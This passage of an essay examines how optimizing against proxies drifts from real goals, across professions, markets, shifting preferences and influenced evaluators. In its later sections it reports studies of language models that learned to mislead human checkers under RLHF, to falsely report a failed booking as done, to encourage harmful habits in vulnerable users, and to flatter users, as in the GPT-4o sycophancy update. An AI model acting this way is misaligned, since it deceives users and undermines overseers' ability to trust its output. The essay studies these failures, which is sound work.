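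A simplified version of the model shows how this happens. Suppose each point of proxy score and each unit of contribution adds one unit of satisfaction, effort e reduces satisfaction by e²/10, and γ is 45 degrees. Satisfaction is then highest when e = 5 × (cos θ + cos(45° − θ)).

| Way of working (θ) | Effort | Proxy score | Contribution to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (proxy only) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
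| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° (goal only) | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

People who work partly for the goal work harder than people who ignore it, so they get higher proxy scores. Selection on the proxy alone therefore settles at about 11 degrees. If each point of proxy score is worth ten times as much, it settles at about 2 degrees, so a large enough prize can outweigh people's concern for the goal.

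In the full simulation, the resting point depended on the quality of the proxy and on how much people cared about the goal. A higher c mostly made the profession reach that point sooner. The number of competitors, which Braganza varied from 10 to 500, mainly affected how much runs differed. When people could choose their way of working instead of inheriting it, they settled about twice as far from pure proxy-seeking. Braganza calls the resting point lock-in, because the profession stays there even though its members value the goal and know how little they contribute to it.

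Braganza chose plausible parameters rather than fitting them to a real profession, so the model shows how drift and stability can arise but not how far any real profession has drifted. Stability in the model also depends on people caring about the goal. That is a reasonable assumption about teachers and scientists but a weaker one about companies, whose owners can replace a manager who gives up profit for a wider goal.

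### Language models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether language models become less honest when trained to win people over. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each chose the one they preferred.

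The researchers then trained the model on the version that most readers chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' reasons. Afterward, the trained model competed with the original on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | False content before | False content after |
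|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false content rose even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Before training, one model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the pitch praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description never mentioned silicone. Readers presumably like specific details, and training didn't reward the model for checking them. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama.

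The gains carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested with them. Participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training, and in 520 of 925 comparisons they said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy.

Some of these increases are small, such as three or four extra misleading sales pitches per thousand. The paper's abstract pairs some gains with increases from a different model or training method, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. Llama's social media posts also became more popular while their false content fell, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more falsehood.

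The experiment also leaves out much of what makes a market competitive. During training, both versions came from the same model, and the simulated readers never changed. Customers couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone and buy from someone else next time, and rivals couldn't point out the false claim. The setup is closer to the laboratory's single optimizer with a fixed judge, but it was measured at only two points, before and after training. It supports the claim that approval and accuracy can diverge under light optimization pressure, but it can't show whether more pressure would eventually leave customers worse off than before, or whether real competitors would have corrected the problem.

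### Failures that no single competitor causes

When a whole industry behaves badly, replacing the worst firm may not help. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause. In one, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies.

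Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that would go much the same way whichever agents filled the roles. Wars and economies are his more obvious examples. Airline pricing may be a mild one. If customers sort flights by advertised price, an airline that includes the baggage fee in that price will appear further down the list and lose bookings to airlines that hide the fee. A more honest chief executive wouldn't change that.

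Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the idea, argued that market structure matters more in such cases than the conduct of particular firms. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, where regulation applies, and whether firms are likely to capture their regulators. If he is right, laboratory tests of each optimizer separately would miss much of what determines the outcome.

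One objection is that a company that faithfully serves its shareholders could automate and trade as efficiently as any other, so competition to produce would give it no reason to act against their interests. The objection is fair, because competition removes good conduct only where that conduct carries a disadvantage that the proxy doesn't offset. The honest airline loses bookings because customers sort by a price that leaves out its rivals' hidden fees. If the website sorted by the full price, the same competition would reward honesty. Critch's scenarios therefore need to specify which harms the market ignores, such as harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. The scenarios are also stories rather than measurements, so they support a possible mechanism but don't show how common it is.

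Some failures can happen without bad conduct or a cost that the market ignores. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) classifies failures that involve several systems at once. He argues that these can happen even when no designer meant the systems to conflict, and that they are more complex than single-system failures and may be harder to prevent.

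Suppose two booksellers let programs set their prices. The first seller's program always sets a price 1 percent below the second's. The second seller doesn't own the book and would have to buy it from the first, so its program charges 25 percent more than the first seller does. Each program uses the other's price as a guide to the book's value. Every round of adjustment multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and after 20 rounds a $30 book costs about $2,100.

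Testing either program alone against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong, no matter how much pressure was applied, because the fault comes from how the two programs interact. But buyers wouldn't pay $2,100, and a third seller who charged $30 would get all the orders.

### When rivals keep each other honest

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) worked out when the kind of discipline a third seller provides is enough. In their model, a user making a decision can consult several AI advisers, all of which try to influence it. For example, a doctor might use advisers sponsored by different drug companies. Each adviser is meant to help the patient get better, but also to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

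The condition on the advisers' biases is that some weighted average of their interests must nearly match the user's. If u is the user's utility and U₁ to U_k are the utilities of the k advisers, then for every action and every state of the world,

|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε.

The weights w are nonnegative and add up to one, and c is any constant. No single adviser has to be close to the user. Collina and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, the user does at most 2ε worse in every equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned adviser. In an equilibrium, no adviser could do better by changing only its own behavior.

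The proof is simplest when the user evaluates all the advisers and then picks the best one. Suppose the user ends up worse off, by more than 2ε, than with a perfectly aligned adviser. Any adviser could then get chosen by behaving like the aligned one. In equilibrium none of them wants to, so none would gain from the user getting aligned advice, and the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise either. But that average is nearly the same as the user's own utility, which would rise by more than 2ε, so the supposition must be false.

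Whether biases cancel therefore matters more than how large they are. The table shows the most a patient could lose under the theorem, on a scale where the best possible treatment is worth at most 1. Every adviser has a bias of 0.3, and physiotherapy is one of the treatments.

| What each adviser favors | 2 companies | 10 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Its own product, and every treatment has a sponsor | 0 | 0 |
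| Its own drug, and physiotherapy has no sponsor | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Any drug over physiotherapy | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the first row, each treatment has one adviser pushing it, so the biases cancel exactly. In the second, adding companies helps because each bias becomes a smaller part of the average. In the third, all the companies want the same thing, so adding more does not improve the guarantee.

Many real industries look like the third row in at least one respect. Every cigarette company gains when people smoke, so competition between brands gives none of them a reason to recommend quitting. All carmakers benefited when the EU's old test understated emissions. The gap between official and on-road emissions grew even though they competed for the same buyers, but we can't tell from the record whether it would have grown faster or slower with fewer manufacturers.

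Collina and colleagues tested their condition on language models. They reworded one prompt in 100 ways to create 100 slightly different advisers, then looked for the weighted combination that best matched the user. Compared with the best single adviser, the combination cut the mean squared error by about half for ethical judgments and by about three quarters for movie ratings. In a third test, combinations of up to nine language models matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model.

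These tests are encouraging, but they measure average error, which is easier to keep low than the worst error over all relevant actions and circumstances, which the theorem limits. A combination could match the user closely on 999 questions and be disastrously wrong on the next. The tests also used weights fitted to the user's known answers. Equal weights did much worse, and for the movie ratings they were less accurate than the best single adviser.

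The condition would also hold in a large enough market if each developer tried to serve the user and made random errors that were independent of other developers' errors. Collina and colleagues' formula for this case implies that, with 100 combinations of action and circumstance, about 1,660 advisers would guarantee an ε of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, though fewer might be enough in practice. But developers who train on the same data and copy each other's methods will share errors.

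Competitors also have to respond to each other, because opposed interests alone aren't enough. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who values a correct verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, so without more information the judge convicts. The prosecutor always says "guilty", which reveals nothing about the case. The defense attorney says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones, which is just honest enough that the judge acquits whenever the attorney says it. If the two lawyers ignore each other, the judge averages 5/3 instead of 2, even though the judge's interests are exactly the sum of theirs. In equilibrium, where each lawyer anticipates the other, the judge would get the full 2.

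The user in the theorem also knows how every adviser behaves, draws the right conclusions from what they tell her, and acts on them perfectly. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized and name these assumptions among its limits. Real customers are closest to this ideal when they buy something often and can judge it quickly, such as lunch. They are furthest from it when they buy a pension or a vitamin pill, because decades may pass before anyone knows whether the product worked, if anyone ever does.

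Competition is also less able to correct bad incentives when they affect a whole system. Braganza notes that economists often expect a firm with bad incentives to lose to a firm with better ones. But if all of academic science has bad incentives, there is no obvious competitor with better ones.

### Why the number of competitors doesn't measure pressure

It may still seem that more competitors must mean more pressure, and so a position further along the laboratory curve. A standard model of contests shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose N equal firms compete for a prize V, such as a contract, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals spend S in total expects to gain

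V × x/(x + S) − x.

Each firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when V × S/(x + S)² = 1, where V is the prize, x is the firm's spending and S is its rivals' total spending. With N equal firms, S is (N − 1)x, so each firm spends V(N − 1)/N² and together they spend V(N − 1)/N.

Going from 2 to 10 firms raises total spending from 0.5V to 0.9V, where V is the value of the prize. Going from 10 to 20 raises it only to 0.95V, because the firms already spend nearly all of V. But each firm's spending falls, from 0.25V with 2 firms to 0.09V with 10 and less than 0.05V with 20. The laboratory's horizontal axis measures how far one optimizer has moved, so if a firm's spending determines how far it moves, each firm moves less along that axis as competitors are added.

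The size of the prize also doesn't show whether firms will buy real improvement or gaming. They will spend on whichever raises their score more cheaply. Suppose real improvement is slightly cheaper until the easy improvements run out, and gaming is slightly cheaper after that. The amount of gaming then depends on whether each firm has its own easy improvements, such as better training for its staff, or all firms draw equally on a common stock, such as a limited number of good sites.

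| Firms | Total spending | Gaming, if each firm has 0.06V of easy improvements | Gaming, if all firms share 0.6V of easy improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50V | 0.38V | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90V | 0.30V | 0.30V |
| 20 | 0.95V | 0 | 0.35V |

Adding firms eliminates gaming in one case and creates it in the other, although total spending is the same in both. The number of optimizers therefore doesn't correspond to a distance along the laboratory curve. Knowing only that an industry had grown from 2 firms to 20, an economist couldn't tell whether its proxy gap had widened.

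Changing the price of gaming has a more predictable effect. If inspectors made gaming more expensive than real improvement at every level, the firms would compete just as hard for the same prize, but all the spending in the table would go to real improvement.

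## What changes when people's goals shift?

The gold reward model stays fixed during a run, but people's standards change, sometimes because of the measure itself. If an exam rewards calculation for ten years, parents may notice that their children can't write and start demanding essays. That moves the target away from the proxy and creates pressure to revise the exam. Alternatively, parents may come to think that education means learning to calculate. The target then moves towards the proxy, and the gap closes without the children learning anything more.

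In both cases, people want something different from what they wanted before. Persuading or deceiving them about what they have received is a separate problem, because it can leave their goals unchanged.

### Learning what the measure leaves out

New rock climbers usually try to advance up a shared scale of difficulty. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen recalls that doing this made him miserable, so he began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as he could. He then enjoyed climbing again. He explains the change with Elijah Millgram's theory that people try out a goal, live with it, and treat interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits them.

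This is an anecdote about one climber, who could ignore the scale without penalty. A teacher whose salary depends on exam results may learn just as clearly what the exam leaves out but still have to teach to it.

People can come to like something less as they gain experience with it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults were assigned to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted some versions to seek a relationship with the user, through humor, simulated emotion and personal disclosure, and others to avoid one. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking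 versions had fallen and ratings of the others had risen. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people want a chatbot that seeks a relationship.

Over longer periods, success on a proxy may itself change the target. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews surveys from many countries in which values differ between generations, and the differences are closely linked to economic security. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that people form their core values under the conditions of their early years, so a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. If a country succeeds in raising incomes, its children may therefore grow up to care less about income and more about autonomy or clean air, even if their parents were right to want the money. It is hard to tell from the surveys, though, how much of the difference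 comes from security and how much from other changes over the same decades.

### Coming to want what is measured

Nguyen mainly writes about the opposite movement, which he calls value capture, in which a person or group adopts a value from outside without adapting it to their own circumstances. Typically, someone has rich or half-formed values, an institution offers a simple and often numerical version, and the simple version comes to dominate their decisions. He describes two friends of a relative who skipped the opera on a European vacation because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

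Using a step count to get healthier isn't value capture if the walker regularly checks whether it is working and would drop it if it weren't. Responding to an incentive isn't value capture either. Nguyen's best-documented case, taken from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, includes both incentives and capture. After *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools, schools that had served local communities or trained activists lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings, and most gave up their distinctive missions. Their administrators may have kept their old values and had no choice, in which case the proxy gap widened in the ordinary way.

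The students are better evidence of a shift in the target. Espeland and Sauder studied prospective students' online discussions and concluded that a majority cared about the rankings directly, instead of working out what they wanted from a legal education. Some of that concern was practical, since employers look at rankings too, and we can't tell from online discussions what the same students would have wanted without rankings. Incentives are a less likely explanation in Nguyen's other institutional case. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments came to care a lot about their position on the United Nations' Human Development Index, even though its creators had called it a gross oversimplification. No concrete reward depended on the index, though prestige may have been a sufficient incentive.

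Surveys could miss some of this. Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for academics who would still say that they value truth and understanding, but who judge each article by its citations. A large change would show up in a record of their choices but not in their answers to a questionnaire about their values.

Economists have studied the broader question of whether markets change what people care about. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviewed evidence from experiments, anthropology and history, and concluded that how a society organizes its economy appears to shape tastes, values and how people see the choices they face. In an experiment reported in *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005), people showed less concern for others in more anonymous settings, and market competition reduced that concern further. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and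 Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments on payments meant to encourage cooperative behavior. The payments often weakened people's moral or public-spirited motives, but sometimes strengthened them.

These experiments support the claim that incentives can change motives. They are weaker evidence for value capture, because someone who stops caring about others hasn't necessarily started caring about the measure. A payment may also change how people see one situation ("this is business") without changing their values elsewhere.

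Kirk and colleagues found something closer to capture. Although the relationship-seeking chatbots became less appealing, their users rated their wish for future AI companionship 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than users of the reserved versions did. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. About 23 percent of all participants came to want their chatbot more over the month while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health. The study lasted only four weeks and recorded people's intentions, not their later behavior. Still, because it assigned participants at random, it is better evidence of cause than the history of the law schools.

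### Changed goals and unstable answers

People also give different answers without having changed their goals. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, where the patients differed in factors such as years of life to be gained, number of dependents and time on the waiting list. Six comparisons came up repeatedly over several sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison changed between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs.

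Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them, or perhaps because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal how or why people change their minds. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing the wording of the question shifted people's stated preferences, though not in the direction the researchers intended. If a ministry surveyed parents every five years and found new priorities, it would first have to rule out a change in the questionnaire as the cause.

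### One history, two curves

Suppose the ministry has ruled that out, and people's goals really have moved. Put society's position and people's ideal on the same line. A metric holds society at 10. People's ideal starts at 0 and moves 20 percent of the remaining distance towards 10 each year, so after t years it is

ideal = 10 × (1 − 0.8^t).

| Year | Ideal | Gap by present values | Gap by original values |
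|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 10 |

Society hasn't moved, so it is exactly as bad as it was by people's original values, even though it has improved every year by their present values. If people had instead learned to dislike the metric and their ideal had moved from 0 to −5, the gap by present values would have grown to 15, again with no change in society.

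The standard used to judge outcomes can also determine whether the downturn seen in the laboratory appears. In a hypothetical example, the metric pushes society from 0 to 10 in steps of 2 a year and then holds it there. People's ideal starts at 4, and after each step it moves 20 percent of the distance to society's new position.

| Year | Society | Ideal | Gap by present values | Gap by original values |
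|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 6 |

Outcomes judged by people's original values improve for two years, then get worse and stay worse, while outcomes judged by their present values improve, worsen and then recover. An economist who compared only the first and last rows would report a large improvement by present values and a serious decline by original values.

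One could combine the two. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves. In this example, society is worse off in year 10 than at the start if original values get more than about 57 percent of the weight, and better off if they get less. Researchers can establish how far people's ideals moved and what moved them, but the weight is an ethical choice.

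Economics has usually avoided this choice by treating wants as given. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel quote Milton Friedman, who defended this as a division of labor in which psychologists explain wants and economists trace their consequences. Albert and Hahnel object that comparing economic systems depends heavily on how each system forms people's wants. Their objection seems right, because if each system taught its members to like what it produced, each would look best by its members' values.

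### Which preferences should an optimizer serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined the same choice for AI systems. The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states θ that a person might be in, each with its own reward function. The rule for what happens next becomes

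T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change both the world and the preferences by which the person judges it.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob would rate being shown them at −100. After the first showing he believes them, and he rates each further showing at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, its total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, it therefore gets the highest total by showing him the theories every time, even though he would originally have preferred that it do nothing.

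Each way of choosing between Bob's preferences has a flaw. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards:

| Standard | Whose preferences judge each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so rewards influence even more freely |
| Initial | The person at the start | Resists later changes of mind |
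| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, with no influence allowed | Rules out helpful influence too |
| Myopic | The person now, with no regard for later steps | Allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
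| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The initial standard can entrench a change that has already happened, even though it looks safe. If the system first encounters Bob after his conversion, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and will convert him again if he drifts away from them. The standard can also change people as a side effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, so the system motivates him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because only his initial preferences count.

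The last standard allows an action only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could reach. This leaves no past or future self with grounds to object, but Bob's two selves disagree so completely that the system can never act. The standard is even harder to apply to an economy, because it is unclear what counts as inaction. For a ministry with an exam, it could mean keeping the exam or abolishing it.

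These toy examples prove that each standard can fail, but not that it usually does. They also show why the formal model can't settle the matter. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers could be identical, but most people would judge the influence differently, for a reason that isn't in the numbers.

Carroll and colleagues think the model could be adapted to a society whose collective preferences change, but leave that to future work. The first table above shows the incentive to change those preferences. A government judged by the gap in present values gains as much from moving people's ideal one point towards 10 as from moving society one point towards the ideal. It will advertise its exam rather than improve its schools if advertising costs less.

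### Later proposals

Kanwal and Tran agree that the last standard is too restrictive. They accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and propose limits on that influence. One limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not regret the course of events when looking back from the end.

Looking back from the end has the same weakness as the final standard. In the first table, people in year 10 would see little to regret about living at 10. Kanwal and Tran include other limits, such as one against manipulation, and these would have to provide most of the protection. They only sketch the problem's structure, so nobody yet knows how well the limits would work together.

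Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated how values change in a population. Each person has an AI assistant with its own picture of that person's values. At every step, people move a share α of the distance towards the assistant's picture and a share w towards the values that suit current conditions. The assistant's picture moves a share λ of the distance towards the person. If conditions change at a steady speed v, and one ignores the influence of neighbors, people's values end up behind by

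lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w).

With w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, people lag 20 steps behind without the assistant's influence. The lag grows to 40 steps when that influence, α, is 0.1, and to 120 when it is 0.5. With α still at 0.5, raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 40 because the assistant's picture is then less out of date. In one simulation with a sudden large change in conditions, strongly influenced people stayed badly adapted but kept using their assistants because they and their assistants still agreed.

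A metric could have the same effect. An exam that reflects what parents wanted 20 years ago may lead today's parents to want it too. In this model, stronger influence worsens the lag from the start, so there is no early improvement like the one in the laboratory. The model also assumes that some set of values is best for any given conditions, which is in effect a third yardstick, though Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claim for it. Their results come from equations and simulations, not from observing people.

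### When adaptation is welcome

Most changes in what people want are ordinary, and institutions bring about many of them on purpose. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend who showed him what to listen for. Schools try to teach children to value fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. If we always judged a society by its original values, we would have to count all of these changes as failures, or at best as no gain. People may also benefit from adopting a measured goal. Nguyen concedes that buyers of fitness trackers often want the numbers to take over, because otherwise they wouldn't exercise, and that the trackers do seem to get people walking.

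Present values also have a democratic advantage, because those who held the original values may be dead and it is people living now who are affected by the result.

The opposing argument is that people can adapt to a loss. Suppose a factory pollutes a river and, after thirty years, few people in the town remember swimming in it. The gap between the river's condition and what they want from it may be close to zero, but their children still can't swim there. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who make a similar argument about people whose expectations about work, care and obedience have adjusted to inequality. Nguyen objects to value capture even when no one has been forced or misled. Institutions choose measures that are easy to count and compare, so a borrowed measure is likely to suit a particular person or community worse than a goal they had adjusted for themselves.

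Evidence can narrow the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting, liking and health separately. People came to want AI companionship more, but neither their liking for it nor their health improved, so the change looks less like growth. For the river, one could ask people who have lived beside both clean and dirty rivers which they prefer, or find out whether the townspeople change their minds after a summer somewhere cleaner. Nguyen's friend could have pointed to the pleasure he now took in jazz. A factory owner whose only evidence is that complaints have stopped has a much weaker case.

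## What changes when optimization affects the evaluators?

A factory that keeps failing inspections can make better products, or it can try to influence the inspections. It can argue with the inspectors until they give in, offer them consulting jobs, ask for the one who was lenient last time, or show them only the clean half of the building. Each of these can raise the pass rate without changing the products.

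Gao and colleagues kept the gold model fixed, so optimization couldn't change it and the decline in quality showed up in the gold score. If an optimizer can influence its evaluators, measured quality may keep rising after real quality has started to fall. The factory's customers still want products that work, but they get worse information about which ones do.

### One pass rate, two causes

Suppose the factory makes 100 products and half are bad. Inspectors pass all the good ones and catch 90 percent of the bad ones, so 55 products pass. The factory wants 70 to pass. It could make 67 good products or get the inspectors to catch only 60 percent of the bad ones.

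| | Good products | Catch rate | Products passed | Share of passed products that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 90% | 55 | 9% |
| Better products | 67 | 90% | 70 | 5% |
| Weaker inspection | 50 | 60% | 70 | 29% |

A ministry that sees only the pass rate and believes inspectors still catch 90 percent will conclude in both cases that the factory has improved.

Weaker inspection also lowers the reward for quality. Turning a bad product into a good one adds 0.9 of a pass on average when inspectors catch 90 percent of bad products, but only 0.6 when they catch 60 percent, because the bad product would often have passed anyway. If the improvement costs 0.7 of the value of a pass, the factory will pay for it under the stricter inspection but not under the weaker one. Suppose the factory then lets the number of good products drop from 50 to 30. With the weaker inspectors, 58 products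 pass, up from 55 at the start. The proxy has risen and the target has fallen, as they do late in a laboratory run, but here the cause is weakened inspection, which the laboratory setup excluded.

Replacing the metric doesn't help if the new one is trained on the same inspectors' judgements. Suppose the ministry trains an automatic checker using the 70 approvals as examples of good products, though 20 of those products are bad. If a fresh coat of paint got the bad ones past the inspectors, the checker will learn to favor paint. Collecting more approvals from the same inspectors adds more examples of the same mistake. Repeated revision can postpone the downturn only if the new judgements come from someone the optimizer hasn't influenced.

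### People who check a language model's answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people caught a model's mistakes before and after the model was trained for human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Another model wrote programs, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers could check every verdict against the correct one.

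The researchers trained the first model against reward models built from other people's judgements. They had too few judgements of programs to do this for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They had noticed in a pilot that their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
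|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns count only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so easier questions can't explain the difference. The readers' catch rate fell from 59 to 35 percent in the first row and from 70 to 52 percent in the last. With the task-specific reward, their overall error rate reached 58.5 percent, worse than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

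The evaluators put in at least as much effort when judging the trained model's work. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more correct, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Because the training method was otherwise the same, that comparison is the best evidence that flaws in the reward caused the problem.

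In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier study, human raters noticed when heavily optimized summaries got worse. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a bad summary of a forum post is easier to recognize than a subtle error in a program. The time limits also matter, and Wen and colleagues didn't test how more capable evaluators would do. They measured only before and after training, so they have no curve to compare with the laboratory curves.

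Their models had no information about the person who would judge a given answer, but an assistant that learns from its own users can learn a lot about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant learned to report that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed with an error the user couldn't see. In another, users talked about a destructive habit, and the assistant learned to encourage those who would reward encouragement. It did this even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

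Harm that falls on so few people is hard to find by sampling. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also often missed the harm.

The researchers added a second evaluator, a language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data, but this helped only partly. In the booking setting, it stopped the false reports of success, but the assistant began talking users out of booking, which was harder for the second model to recognize. Mixing in standard safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, yet it improved the assistant's scores on the safety tests.

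Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about which rater will judge its output and has to rely on weaknesses that most raters share. Schools use the same protection when they send exam papers to anonymous markers.

### An update that users liked

The users in that experiment were language models, so it couldn't show how real people would rate such behavior. Some evidence came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

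*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Combining metrics can reduce error, but adding a bad metric can also reduce the influence of a good one.

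Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, realized by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

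This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that the update made users worse judges, since their approval may have been a poor measure of what was good for them from the start. But evaluators in a real product did approve of a change that its developer soon considered harmful. The damage was brief because OpenAI had kept the old model and could go back to it. A school system that had spent ten years pleasing the wrong judges couldn't reverse the changes as quickly.

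### Persuading the judges

Evaluators such as voters and donors often decide by listening to arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had researched the issues for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

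In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far it changed opinions, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims participants heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up. Evaluators who rely on a feeling of having learned something are therefore poorly protected against false claims.

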